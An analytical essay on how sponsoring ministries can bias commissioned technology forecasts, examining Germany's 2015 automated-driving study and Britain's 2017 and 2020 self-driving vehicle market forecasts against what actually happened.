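# Sponsor Bias in Government-Commissioned Technology Forecasts

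## What a commissioned technology forecast is and how a sponsor can shape it

Governments often pay outside experts, such as consultancies or university institutes, to estimate what a new technology will be able to do and how much it will be worth to the country. These estimates are called commissioned forecasts, and the public body that pays for one and sets its terms is the sponsor. In many cases the sponsor is an economics, industry or transport ministry that also funds the technology as part of its industrial policy, meaning state action to build up chosen industries at home. Such a ministry would like the forecast to be accurate, but it would also like the estimate to be high. Sponsor bias is the distortion that may result from wanting a high estimate.

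In January 2021 the British government announced in a news release, *UK on the cusp of a transport revolution*, that self-driving vehicles were "set to be worth nearly £42 billion by 2035". The figure came from *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre that the government helps to fund, wrote the forecast with two consultancies. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit responsible for the technology, commissioned it. By then the government had put £200 million into research and development on these vehicles. None of this is improper or shows that the forecast was wrong.

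### Why ministries buy forecasts

The most obvious reason to commission a technology forecast is to choose what to fund. Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) interviewed staff at eleven American agencies for *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*. Those who looked five to twenty years ahead were mostly research funders deciding which fields and projects to back. Those who looked less than five years ahead wanted warning of new threats, or of products that might need export controls. Many staff wanted help keeping up with current developments more than a view of the future.

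A published forecast of economic value can also justify spending. Connected Places Catapult wrote that the 2017 edition of its forecast had "helped to justify investment in the sector". A forecast can attract investors, and the 2021 news release quotes the Minister for Investment and names start-ups that raised private money after receiving state support. It can also coordinate firms. A sensor maker will not build a factory unless it expects orders from carmakers, and carmakers hold back until they can count on the sensors, so a shared, dated figure gives both something to plan around. For these purposes, a high number is useful to the sponsor whether or not it is right, at least for a while. The same document often has to serve these purposes and guide the choice of what to fund.

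### From capability to national value

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do by a given date, while a value forecast predicts the money, output or jobs it will bring. A value forecast depends not only on capability but also on adoption (how many people or firms buy the technology once it works), the total value of what they buy, and the share of that value that stays in the country, even when the reader sees only the final figure.

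Suppose a ministry orders a forecast for driverless forklifts in a country with 10,000 warehouses. The forecaster expects that by 2035 the machines will be able to work in 60 per cent of the warehouses and that half of those warehouses will buy them. The forecaster also expects each buyer to spend €1 million a year and domestic manufacturers to win 40 per cent of the sales.

10,000 × 0.60 × 0.50 × €1 million × 0.40 = €1.2 billion a year

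Now suppose each of the four estimates is a quarter too high. The machines can in fact work in 48 per cent of warehouses, 40 per cent of those buy them, each buyer spends €800,000, and domestic manufacturers win 32 per cent of the sales.

10,000 × 0.48 × 0.40 × €0.8 million × 0.32 = €0.49 billion a year

Each of the four estimates was a quarter too high, so the forecast is about 2.4 times the outcome (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.44). A reviewer who checked the estimates one at a time might have accepted each one. If two had been a quarter too high and the other two a fifth too low, the errors would have cancelled exactly. In practice they may well not cancel, because the steps depend on each other. If the machine arrives late, sales start late, and domestic manufacturers with few customers at home have less to build an export trade on.

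The €1.2 billion is also only sales. Economists measure a sector's contribution by its gross value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it uses up. A manufacturer that buys most of its parts adds much less than it sells. Connected Places Catapult made a real forecast of this kind for self-driving vehicles. It multiplied expected uptake by price to get the size of the market, estimated imports and exports from past trade in similar products, and then derived output, value added and jobs. Its central case, or main estimate, put the British market at £41.7 billion in 2035, with direct value added of £6.3 billion from making the vehicles and £2.7 billion from making the automation technology. The market figure counts the full price of each vehicle, including the seats and engine, even if a foreign factory built it. The £6.3 billion doesn't subtract losses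 elsewhere, and the Catapult warned that jobs making these vehicles would displace jobs making ordinary ones.

### Error, lean and intent

Every forecaster makes mistakes, so a single error is little evidence of bias. *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a housing scheme whose model predicted about 140,000 new homes. An arithmetical error had inflated the figure, which was corrected to about 108,000. This error made the scheme look better, but such errors can just as easily make a scheme look worse.

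Bias is a tendency to err consistently in one direction. Detecting it requires the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, for many forecasts. Errors from unbiased forecasters should roughly balance around zero, while the average error of biased forecasters stays above or below it. Optimism produces positive errors in forecasts of sums of money and negative errors in forecasts of dates, because an optimist expects the technology too early. Official economic forecasters already check for bias. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances, has a legal duty to assess its own accuracy every year, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) lists finding "persistent forecast difference or bias" as one purpose of the assessment. A one-off technology forecast usually comes with no such duty.

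A forecast can be biased without any intent to mislead, through optimism bias, the tendency to expect better results than occur. In *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, the British Treasury treats this tendency as an established fact and tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefit. They should base the size of the correction on the average past error on similar proposals, a set of cases that forecasters call a reference class. But this rule covers the appraisal of proposals. The manual tells officials to leave gross value added out of the comparison between options, though it accepts that the measure may be used in the broader research that shapes policy. A forecast of a whole industry's future value belongs to that broader research, so it can influence policy without going through the correction.

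Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate shading of a forecast to win approval or money. The best-known argument for its importance comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects. His *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". In 2003 Flyvbjerg debated the issue in the *Harvard Business Review* with Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who blamed cost overruns mainly on optimism. Flyvbjerg's side argued that experts who were only optimistic would have learned from decades of overruns, but Lovallo and Kahneman doubted that experts learn so reliably. By Flyvbjerg's account, he and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate, and that deliberate distortion matters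 more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

It is unclear where technology forecasts fall on that scale. Flyvbjerg's evidence comes largely from projects where a single estimate helps decide whether the project is built, and few technology forecasts have that much influence on their own. But the penalty for being wrong is very weak. The National Audit Office observed that the officials in charge of major defence projects typically changed post every two to three years. Everyone who approved a forecast for 2035 will probably have retired, or at least changed post, by then. In any case, a consistent lean fits both explanations, so signed errors alone cannot show intent.

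### Potential studies and conditional forecasts

A potential study estimates what a country could gain if stated conditions hold, for instance if every factory that might use a technology adopts it. Newspapers sometimes report these studies as forecasts, though they were never meant as predictions. The word "could" is accurate but predictably misleads readers. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) asked people to complete sentences about product characteristics that varied, such as the life of laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants said that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. So speakers use "can" for the extreme, but in a further experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe something probable. Battery life is very different from national income, but a similar mismatch is likely when an analyst calculates an upper limit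 and a minister reads it as an expectation.

A conditional forecast applies only if a named condition, such as a budget, is met. Climate researchers call a statement that rests on extra assumptions about the future a projection rather than a forecast, though Sylak-Glassman and colleagues use the two words interchangeably for long-range work. If the condition isn't met, the forecast can't be tested. For example, if a laboratory promises a machine in twenty years provided its budget doubles, and the budget doesn't double, the lack of a machine doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Conditions also tend to be dropped as results are passed up to decision-makers. The person who worked closely with a forecasting tool was not the decision-maker in any of the agencies that Sylak-Glassman and colleagues studied. The results passed through analysts, and sometimes a junior decision-maker, each of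 whom could shorten the message.

In the British vehicle forecast, the Connected Places Catapult's job estimates depended on the assumption that British manufacturers would keep their current standing in world trade. The news release announced "nearly 40,000 jobs" without mentioning this assumption, and it gave the market figure without the low and high scenarios.

Vague terms cause a similar difficulty because they obscure the resolution criterion, the rule fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. According to the release, 40 per cent of new cars sold in 2035 could have "self-driving capabilities". The Catapult counts any car that can at least drive itself in some conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. A reader who pictured a car with no driver would score the same forecast differently.

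### Where a sponsor can influence the result

A sponsor's first and perhaps largest chance to shape a forecast comes when it writes the question. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked its contractors to quantify "the industrial opportunity to the UK", so the answer would be the size of an opportunity. The contractors left out any loss of business for taxi firms and motor insurers, but they also left out the benefits of safety and time saved, so the scope did not only favour the sponsor. Anyone can check this in the published report, but the public rarely sees the questions that a ministry considered and dropped.

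The best evidence on how British departments behave at this stage and later ones comes from *Evaluation under contract*, a study by the LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics. The group surveyed some two hundred academics who had evaluated policies for government, and found that official involvement was clearly associated with favourable reports only when it concerned the wording of the questions. One interviewee had understood from the outset that the report was meant to show that a programme was cost-effective. Motives are harder to establish. *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake* (Cox and Barbrook-Johnson, 2021) lists political influence among the obstacles to good commissioning, along with tight funding and unhelpful timeframes. A short deadline can rule out a careful method even when nobody wants a particular answer.

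Then the sponsor picks a contractor. The report names the winner, but the ministry usually doesn't publish the losing bids or the reasons for its choice. A contractor who hopes for another commission may, without being asked, lean towards an answer the sponsor would welcome. The LSE GV314 Group call this docility, and it leaves no trace because the sponsor makes no request. In the 2020 vehicle forecast, the Catapult was also judging its own earlier work, since it was revising what it called "our 2017 Market Forecast".

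Forecasters of a new technology have few sales figures to use as source data, so they ask the people who are building it. The vehicle forecast's acknowledgements list three companies that took part in the consultation, including FiveAI and Oxbotica. The news release lists both, the first under its later name Five, as recipients of government research support. The sponsor also gave input through workshops or interviews, as did the Bank of England and the Office for National Statistics, which also reviewed the economic method and had no obvious interest in a high figure. An acknowledgements page like this is a good public record of who contributed, but it does not show which number came from whom.

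The sponsor and contractor may also agree the scenarios together. Choosing which one to call "central" can have a large effect, because that scenario supplies the headline figure. In the Connected Places Catapult's forecast, direct value added from making self-driving vehicles in 2035 ranged from £2.4 billion in the low scenario to £14.0 billion in the high one. In *The Green Book* a central estimate is the most likely value, but the Catapult described its central scenario as one of "moderate" uptake, which is a weaker claim. Readers can find the uptake assumptions in the appendix, but they can seldom check whether the sponsor argued for one curve over another, because minutes of those meetings are rarely published.

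Sponsors' comments on drafts are the hardest influence for outsiders to see, because the public gets only the final version. About half of the academics in the LSE survey had received requests for substantial changes to their findings. One described daily emails and calls demanding the removal of an unflattering analysis, which eventually disappeared from the executive summary. Many comments must be harmless or helpful, since officials know their own programmes and catch real mistakes. The survey is an imperfect guide to technology forecasts because it concerns evaluations of existing policies, and because the commercial researchers first approached for it never replied, though consultancies write many commissioned forecasts.

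The last step is the press release, which the sponsor writes itself and anyone can compare with the report. The British release presented £41.7 billion as the "full economic value" of self-driving vehicles. In the report, that sum is a year's sales, and the contractors had explicitly declined to estimate the wider economic effects.

### Two claims to test

The charge of sponsor bias combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that commissioned forecasts tend to be optimistic, with dates too early and sums too large more often than chance would produce. Researchers can settle this by measuring the direction and size of each forecast's error, provided the sample includes forecasts that proved too cautious.

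The other claim is that sponsorship causes the lean. The sponsor effect is the part of a forecast's error that comes from who paid for it, and it could be zero even if every commissioned forecast were too high. Ministries tend to order forecasts of a technology when many people are excited about it, and forecasters with no government client may be just as excited. For example, the Connected Places Catapult cited a commercial market report that put the world market for autonomous vehicles at more than $550 billion by 2026. The Catapult's own central estimate for 2025 was £16.3 billion. Testing this claim therefore requires comparing forecasts of the same technology, for similar dates, that different people paid for.

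## Germany's 2015 study of automated driving on motorways

In November 2015, German researchers commissioned by the economics ministry forecast how many self-driving cars would be sold worldwide in 2020 and 2025, and how much of the revenue Germany would earn. Both years have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

*Hochautomatisiertes Fahren auf Autobahnen* (Cacilo, Schmidt et al., 2015) covers the technology, law and economics of highly automated motorway driving in about 350 pages. Its subtitle refers to conclusions for industrial policy. Most of the team worked at Fraunhofer IAO, an applied research institute in Stuttgart. They worked with a sister institute for communications systems, a legal and environmental research institute, and a consultancy.

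### Levels of driving automation

Most engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, to describe how much of the driving a car can take over. The German study used a slightly different set of terms, which came mainly from the Federal Highway Research Institute.

| SAE level | Who does what | Closest German term in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | driver only |
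| 1 | The car either steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the rest | assisted |
| 2 | The car does both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time | partly automated |
| 3 | The car drives under set conditions; the driver may look away but must take over on a signal | highly automated |
| 4 | The car drives under set conditions or in a set area, and can bring itself to a safe stop | fully automated |
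| 5 | The car drives wherever a person could | autonomous |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for the forecast. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver is responsible throughout. At Level 3 the driver can read a book, and the manufacturer is liable while the system is on, as the data company S&P Global explains in a 2026 market review.

The German study's term "highly automated" can mislead English readers because it means roughly Level 3, while SAE uses "high automation" for Level 4, where nobody has to be ready to take over. Cacilo and colleagues complained that the press used "autonomous driving" for everything and so raised expectations that engineers could not yet meet.

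### What the ministry asked and whom the researchers asked

The ministry mainly wanted to know how much value added and employment Germany could gain, and what it would take for the country to become both the lead market and the lead supplier for highly automated driving on motorways. Because the first question was about what Germany could gain, the study was always likely to estimate potential. The ministry was also funding the technology. In August 2015 it had started to support Ko-HAF, a research project on highly automated driving led by Continental, a large German car-parts maker. However, the brief also asked whether newcomers might disrupt the industry.

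Much of the evidence came from industry. The researchers interviewed experts at carmakers, suppliers, consultancies, IT firms and research institutes, and asked companies for data on where their staff worked. About 40 people from industry, politics and science then met in June 2015 to approve the indicators for comparing Germany with the United States, Japan and China.

Cacilo and colleagues saw no fundamental technical obstacle to highly automated driving on German motorways by 2020, and they expected sales to take off from 2018. They based their roadmap on company announcements and admitted that it mostly reproduced the optimistic statements of firms with products to announce. A German carmaker had promised a first system for 2017 that would work only in traffic jams. Some critics thought highly automated driving would be realistic only some years after 2020. The researchers saw no reason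 to agree, citing the traffic-jam assistants already on sale and the many test drives by German carmakers.

That reply was weak, because a traffic-jam assistant is a Level 2 system and relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, while a Level 3 system has to detect its own limits early enough to hand over safely. In interviews, one supplier had told the researchers that the step from partly to highly automated driving took several times the effort of the step before it, and an industry expert had put the cost of proving such a car safe at a thousand times that of an electronic stability system. The researchers also mentioned in a footnote that Prometheus, a European research programme that ran from 1986 to 1994, had failed to meet the hopes of its day for highly automated driving. They could have used Prometheus as the starting point for a reference class.

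### How the 8.8 billion euros adds up

The study's headline is that driver assistance and highly automated driving together could bring Germany €8.789 billion of value added in 2025. The starting point is a sales curve that the researchers combined from the work of four commercial firms: Navigant, IHS, Berylls and Frost & Sullivan. It put world sales of highly automated cars at 197,333 in 2020 and 6.22 million in 2025. The price is an average of €3,657 for the extra equipment, before tax. (Counting only the equipment was more careful than the later British forecasts, which counted the whole car.)

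197,333 cars × €3,657 ≈ €722 million world market in 2020

To estimate Germany's share, the researchers assigned German carmakers 71 per cent of the market and German suppliers 52.5 per cent of the supply business. They then adjusted for work that German firms do abroad. Carmakers, for example, did 92 per cent of their development at home, but suppliers only 49 per cent. Finally, they subtracted parts and services bought from other industries, which left about €142 million of value added in Germany, or roughly a fifth of the world market.

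The study multiplied this 2020 figure by 31.5 to estimate the 2025 value. It assumed that value added from driver-assistance systems, such as lane keeping and automatic distance control, would grow by 15 per cent a year from €2.14 billion in 2020.

€142 million × 31.5 ≈ €4.47 billion from highly automated driving

€2.14 billion × 1.15⁵ ≈ €4.30 billion from driver assistance

The sum is €8.78 billion, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Almost half of it is unrelated to cars that let the driver look away.

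The factor of 31.5 is 6.22 million divided by 197,333, so the calculation keeps the price at €3,657 while sales rise more than thirtyfold. Yet the same report warns that these systems could become a commodity and that prices could collapse. It also cites market research in which a price of €3,000 already put some customers off.

A factor of 31.5 over five years means that sales double every year, so the result is very sensitive to the launch date. If the cars arrive one year late and sales then grow as predicted, the 2025 figure for highly automated driving falls by half. If they arrive four years late, it falls to a sixteenth, or about €0.28 billion.

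The researchers checked their sales figure for Germany by a second method. They took the makers' announced launch dates, assumed that 30 per cent of buyers of the relevant models would pay for the option, and arrived at 46,015 cars, very close to the 45,929 that the first method had given for German roads by 2020. But both methods assume that the makers would launch on time, so the agreement is no evidence for that assumption, which mattered most.

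### From the report to the press release

Cacilo and colleagues acknowledged that their forecast assumes Germany keeps its existing share of the business. They called this assumption "very optimistic" and said that it produced an optimistic result within the range of conceivable scenarios. They repeated the warning in the chapters with the calculations but published no lower figure alongside the €8.789 billion, so readers had no central case to quote.

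The sales curve carried no such label, although it could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred. The German share could hardly have been wrong by more than a factor of three or four, since it started at a fifth of the market and losing three quarters of that would have been a disaster for the industry.

In December 2015 the contractor, Fraunhofer IAO, published its own press release, *Automated driving is a huge opportunity* (2015). It gave the €8.8 billion figure and its condition, that German firms would hold their market shares and locations, but left out the researchers' view that this condition was optimistic. It added that the growth "would generate around 120,000 jobs".

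The report's account of those jobs is more modest. The 120,000 combines 70,031 workers in the car industry and 48,765 in other industries, the number needed to produce €8.789 billion of value added. Some of these workers were already employed, including about 5,400 in the car industry who made or developed assistance systems in 2014. In the chapter on assistance systems, the researchers explain that the jobs are not necessarily additional either. Their experts expected household spending on cars to stay about the same in real terms. A buyer who paid for automatic lane keeping would therefore choose a smaller car or a less powerful engine, and German firms earn a great deal from engines. For this reason, Cacilo and colleagues described the shift as chiefly a risk for Germany. The same reasoning applies to highly automated driving, which households would pay for from the same budget.

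In the British case of 2021, the sponsor's own news release left out the assumption behind its job figure. In the German case, the contractor's press office kept the main condition but left out the researchers' warnings, though the ministry also stood to gain from the larger claim.

### What happened to Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to sell a Level 3 car in Germany. The national vehicle authority approved its system, Drive Pilot, in December 2021, and customers could order it from May 2022. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot. The study had forecast world sales of almost 200,000 for 2020, but there were none that year because no carmaker yet had an approved system on the market.

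At first Drive Pilot worked only up to 60 km/h, in good weather and on approved motorways. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Cacilo and colleagues had treated 60 km/h as the minimum for highly automated driving on a motorway and warned that drivers would not accept a slower system, although they expected the first versions to work only in traffic jams. S&P Global put the price at €6,000 to €7,000, which was also higher than they had assumed. In the United States the limit was 40 miles an hour (about 64 km/h). Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Drive Pilot worked there only by day, on some highways in California and Nevada, for a subscription of $2,500 a year.

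In 2026 both German makers dropped these systems, at least for now. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new version of its flagship S-Class, and a spokesman said it did not want to offer a system without much benefit for customers. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable, and BMW is removing it from the revised 7 Series. Stellantis, the group that owns Fiat and Peugeot, had shelved its own system in 2025.

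Exact sales are hard to establish, but the study's data give a generous upper limit. The study lists six German model lines as early candidates for the technology, including mid-range models such as the BMW 5 Series that never got it. Together these lines sold about 138,000 cars a year in Germany. Even if every one of those cars had carried a Level 3 system in 2025, sales would have been about 2 per cent of the predicted 6.22 million. At €7,000 each and with the study's German share, that would be roughly €190 million of value added, against a forecast of €4.47 billion. The true figure must be far lower, because S&P Global describes the systems as available only in very limited numbers.

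| | Forecast in 2015 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sales | 2018 | 2022 in Germany |
| Highly automated cars sold in 2020 | 197,333 | none |
| Highly automated cars sold in 2025 | 6.22 million | well under 138,000 |
| Price of the system | €3,657 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Driverless cars at normal speeds on public roads | not before 2030 | robotaxis from 2020 |

The other half of the €8.8 billion, from driver assistance, is much harder to check. The researchers noted that official statistics record output by industry and cannot be broken down by car component. No statistical office publishes the value added by German lane-keeping systems, for example, so nobody could later check the figure the ministry had commissioned without rebuilding the whole model.

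One defence of the forecast is that it was conditional. Cacilo and colleagues correctly wrote that highly automated driving needed far-reaching changes in the law. The United Nations rules on steering in force in 2015 allowed automatic steering only at parking speeds, and the international rules for Level 3 took effect only in 2021. These legal limits probably explain much of the four-year delay, but they don't explain why the German makers later withdrew. The international rules now allow Level 3 driving up to 130 km/h, and Germany is one of the few countries to have adopted them.

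S&P Global concludes that the first Level 3 systems worked technically but were not commercially viable. If so, the forecast of their capability was fairly accurate, but the forecast of their value failed because adoption fell short. The study included a warning sign from an expert at a carmaker, who had told the researchers that demand would rise quickly if the system worked on most of the motorway network and seldom handed back control. The early systems met neither condition. Meanwhile, BMW's cheaper Level 2 system, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they kept watching the road, was evidently good enough for many buyers.

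The market may still develop later. Mercedes is working on a new Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour (130 km/h), according to the trade magazine WardsAuto, and a Mercedes spokesman expects something much more useful within two or three years. S&P Global thinks cheaper sensors and better software will help, but it expects Level 3 to remain a niche until 2030. IHS, one of the four firms behind the 2015 sales curve, merged into S&P Global in 2022, so this forecast is a change of view.

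The largest error in the study therefore came from commercial forecasters whom the ministry had not hired. It is impossible to know whether a different sponsor would have picked a different curve, but this one was available to anyone and others believed it. The researchers themselves decided to dismiss the critics. They were similarly optimistic in their chapter on industrial policy, where they argued that highly automated cars would spread much faster than electric ones. They supported this by comparing a forecast of 6 million highly automated cars in 2025 with a count of the 740,000 electric cars on the road at the time of the study. Electric cars have since come to sell in the millions every year.

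### Google and the driverless route

The same researchers were too cautious about driverless cars. They did not expect ones with normal speeds and abilities on public roads before 2030, and the press release placed them well after 2020. The researchers allowed that driverless vehicles could come sooner in limited areas or at low speeds.

In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week and had covered over 270 million miles without a driver by June. In China, Baidu announced in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week. The study's exception for limited areas could cover these cars,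 because they keep to areas that their operators have mapped. But the exception was meant for slow shuttles and private sites, and these cars drive at ordinary city speeds in ordinary traffic.

The researchers also expected automation to begin on motorways, where there are no crossings or oncoming traffic, and reach cities last, but the reverse happened. In November 2026 Waymo was still operating in cities but had paused its driverless freeway rides after California barred them over trouble at a construction closure.

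Cacilo and colleagues devoted two chapters to this possibility. In one, they asked whether driverless cars could be a disruptive innovation, meaning a product that starts out worse than the established one, finds a few customers in a niche and improves until it takes over the main market. They found that driverless cars fitted the pattern well. A small, slow vehicle in one city district cannot compete with a Mercedes, but it offers something new, and its makers can improve it quickly. The researchers contrasted this with the German industry's plan to add one assistance system after another.

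The other chapter is about Google, which by then had driven 2.7 million test kilometres with 20 cars. Google had also started with highly automated driving on motorways, but said it gave this up because people trusted the system too quickly and were no longer fit to take over. The German carmakers were about to spend years on the approach Google had rejected. However, the researchers also recorded a less flattering account, in which Google built its own cars because the carmakers had refused to cooperate. They also cited a forecast by IHS that Google would test in cities for another three to five years, begin a commercial service in some niche from 2020, and expand from about 2025. This forecast proved very accurate, although IHS was one of the firms whose Level 3 figures were so far off.

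None of this affected the €8.8 billion figure. The model multiplies the price of a piece of equipment by the number of cars that carry it, so it leaves out companies that own the cars and sell rides. The 71 per cent share for German makers is based on their strength in luxury cars, where new options usually appear first. That is a sensible basis for estimating who will sell expensive extras to private buyers, but a poor one for estimating who will run taxi fleets. The researchers thought shared driverless cars might reduce car ownership, which would reduce value added in Germany, but they did not quantify this either.

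The gap can be partly explained by what the ministry asked, which was how Germany could become the lead market and lead supplier for highly automated driving on motorways, a product that German premium makers were already planning. Germany got what the ministry wanted, since German makers led sales of Level 3 cars and most of the roads open to those cars were German, but the cars had very few buyers. The researchers noticed a similar pattern in research funding, which had concentrated on the needs of carmakers and suppliers, while projects on driverless vehicles were under-represented. They recommended public trials of driverless cars in German cities.

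The 2015 study implied a world market of almost €23 billion for highly automated systems in 2025. Neither these systems nor robotaxis have so far produced sales close to that. At a guessed $20 a ride, Waymo's half a million rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year. A forecast that applied the same growth rates to robotaxis would also have been much too high.

The focus on German premium makers probably did more harm to the estimate of who would supply the technology. Cacilo and colleagues expected software to make up about half of the value added, and they warned that large technology companies might dominate it. Mercedes is now testing a driverless S-Class taxi in Abu Dhabi and talking to Uber about a robotaxi service. The American chip company NVIDIA is Mercedes's partner for the core computing and the AI software, according to WardsAuto.

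## Britain's 2017 and 2020 market forecasts for self-driving vehicles

The British government commissioned forecasts of the market for self-driving vehicles in 2017 and 2020, from nearly the same team and with the same scope. Readers can therefore check each forecast against what happened and see which figures the team changed after several slow years.

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles sponsored both forecasts. The Transport Systems Catapult, a predecessor of the Connected Places Catapult, managed the first edition, and the consultancies Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics wrote it. They openly stated that its purpose was to help the Centre "build a business case for UK government support", including support for projects the Centre was already funding.

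### The 2017 scenarios

Element Energy took its demand estimates from published forecasts of self-driving vehicles' share of world sales. The central case followed the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which in 2015 had compared the expected cost of the equipment with what 1,500 American consumers said they would pay. The high case followed Goldman Sachs and the top of a range from McKinsey, and the low case followed the bottom of McKinsey's range. All of them covered vehicles of Level 3 and above.

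The central case had 11.88 million self-driving cars and vans sold worldwide in 2025, almost the same as the high case's 11.94 million and 54 times the low case's 220,000. Readers interested in 2025 therefore had, in effect, only two forecasts, and the larger was labelled "central". By 2035 the central case was well below the high one.

To derive a British forecast from a global one, Element Energy followed Goldman Sachs in assuming that Europe would adopt self-driving vehicles faster than other regions. One reason it gave was Europe's early start on testing and regulation, particularly in Britain. This assumption more than doubled the forecast share of sales, from about 11 per cent worldwide to 24 per cent in Britain, or 790,000 of 3.32 million new cars and vans. Most of the market value then came from multiplying sales by the average price of a Level 3 car.

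790,000 × £22,600 ≈ £17.9 billion

Lorries and buses brought the total for 2025 to £19 billion. Only about £3,800 of each car's price was for the self-driving equipment.

In the low case, 7,000 self-driving cars and vans would be sold in Britain in 2025. This scenario assumed that engineers would fail to solve the hardest technical problems within ten years, that accidents would bring bad publicity, and that regulations "excluding those in the UK" would hold the vehicles back. Even the most pessimistic scenario therefore assumed that British rules would be ready. The government paying for the forecast was responsible for those rules, and a contractor would have found it awkward to include its client's own delay in the numbers. There is no evidence that anyone avoided the subject on purpose, but this assumption turned out to matter most.

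The contractors also had to decide how Britain would compare with the rest of Europe. Three world scenarios and three positions for Britain (ahead, average or behind) gave nine possible combinations, of which they reported four. Britain was ahead in two of these and behind only in the low case, so the forecasts did not show what would happen if the world market grew as expected and Britain lagged.

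### What the sponsor agreed

The 2017 report records the sponsor's part in it unusually clearly. Element Energy wrote that the scenarios "have been reviewed and agreed with TSC and CCAV", meaning the Catapult and the sponsor, the Centre. A table near the front lists a first draft dated 20 March 2017, versions of 5 April and 27 April that each answered comments from both bodies, and a final version of 15 May that incorporated "final CCAV comments".

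This proves that the Centre saw the assumptions behind the result, had the chance to object to them, and approved them, so the £19 billion estimate was not independent of its sponsor. But the record does not show what the comments were, so it does not show that the Centre raised any number. The comments may have corrected mistakes, asked for clearer wording, or even asked for lower figures. The choice of central case also has an innocent explanation, since BCG was a well-known source with a stated method. The contractors also had a more flattering version, in which Britain led Europe and the market reached £35 billion in 2025, but they used it only as a variant.

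The first draft would probably settle the question, since anyone could compare its scenarios with the final ones, but the government has published only the final version. The team deserves credit for printing the list of drafts, as the front pages of the 2020 edition have no such list.

### The 2020 revision

The Centre wrote the British uptake scenarios for the second edition itself. According to Connected Places Catapult, the Centre's staff used "internal modelling" and observations of the market, and the Catapult and Element Energy then validated the result. This is much stronger evidence of the sponsor's influence than the list of drafts, because the Centre supplied the most important input. The contractors also derived the sales curves for other regions from the British one, because they assumed that Britain was the "epicentre" of innovation and uptake.

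The table shows each edition's forecast for the value of the British market, in billions of pounds. The 2017 figures are in 2015 prices and the 2020 figures are in 2019 prices, and the two price levels differ by about 5 per cent.

| Year | 2017 edition: low / central / high | 2020 edition: low / central / high |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | under 0.5 / 19 / 37 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 6.2 |
| 2030 | 2 / 25 / 85 | 3.8 / 11.2 / 38.3 |
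| 2035 | 5 / 28 / 89 | 16.2 / 41.7 / 82.4 |

Between the 2017 and 2020 editions, the central estimate for 2025 fell by more than 90 per cent, while the one for 2035 rose by 42 per cent after inflation. The 2017 edition forecast that the market would grow by half between 2025 and 2035, whereas the 2020 edition forecast 28-fold growth, or nearly 40 per cent a year.

The first edition had also forecast British sales of £6 billion in 2020, or roughly a quarter of a million vehicles at the prices it assumed. Actual sales that year were zero. The second edition's forecast begins at 2025. The Catapult acknowledged the "slow progression of the market", but it didn't compare the earlier figure for 2020 with actual sales.

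The 2020 forecast attributed the rise in Britain's expected 2035 market value to lower sales of self-driving vehicles than previously forecast, but a higher price for each. This fits the global figures. Expected sales in 2035 fell from 34 million vehicles to 22 million and the value of the market fell from £935 billion to £650 billion, so the value per vehicle rose. The explanation does not fit Britain, where expected sales went up.

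1.16 million vehicles × £25,300 ≈ £29.3 billion (2017 edition, in 2019 prices)

1.36 million vehicles × £30,700 ≈ £41.7 billion (2020 edition)

The 2020 edition forecast 17 per cent more vehicles than the 2017 edition, each worth 21 per cent more, and the extra vehicles accounted for nearly half of the rise in market value. A footnote describes the new British figure as "more conservative" than the old one, but the old figure it gives is lower. This looks like careless editing, not concealment. The top of the range did fall, from 3.74 million vehicles to 2.6 million, but the bottom rose from about 0.2 million to 0.5 million.

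A later start cannot explain the extra vehicles either, because delaying the first edition's sales curve would have lowered the share forecast for 2035. To get a higher share, the Centre had to assume a steeper curve or a higher ceiling. The Catapult described the new curve as S-shaped, with early buyers bringing down the price until the mass market follows, but it published no calculation showing why the ceiling had risen.

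The price increase is easier to explain, and much of it is unrelated to automation. The contractors now expected most new British cars to be electric by 2035 and assumed that electric cars would cost considerably more than petrol ones. Because the forecast counts the full price of each vehicle, the cost of batteries made the market for self-driving vehicles look bigger. Self-driving technology accounts for about £3.6 billion of the £12.4 billion rise.

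The 2017 forecast estimated that making self-driving vehicles and their technology would contribute £8.1 billion of value added in Britain in 2035, or about £8.5 billion in 2019 prices. The 2020 forecast raised this to £9.0 billion. Value added, the measure closest to what the country would gain, therefore rose by about 6 per cent, while the measure that made the headlines rose by 42 per cent.

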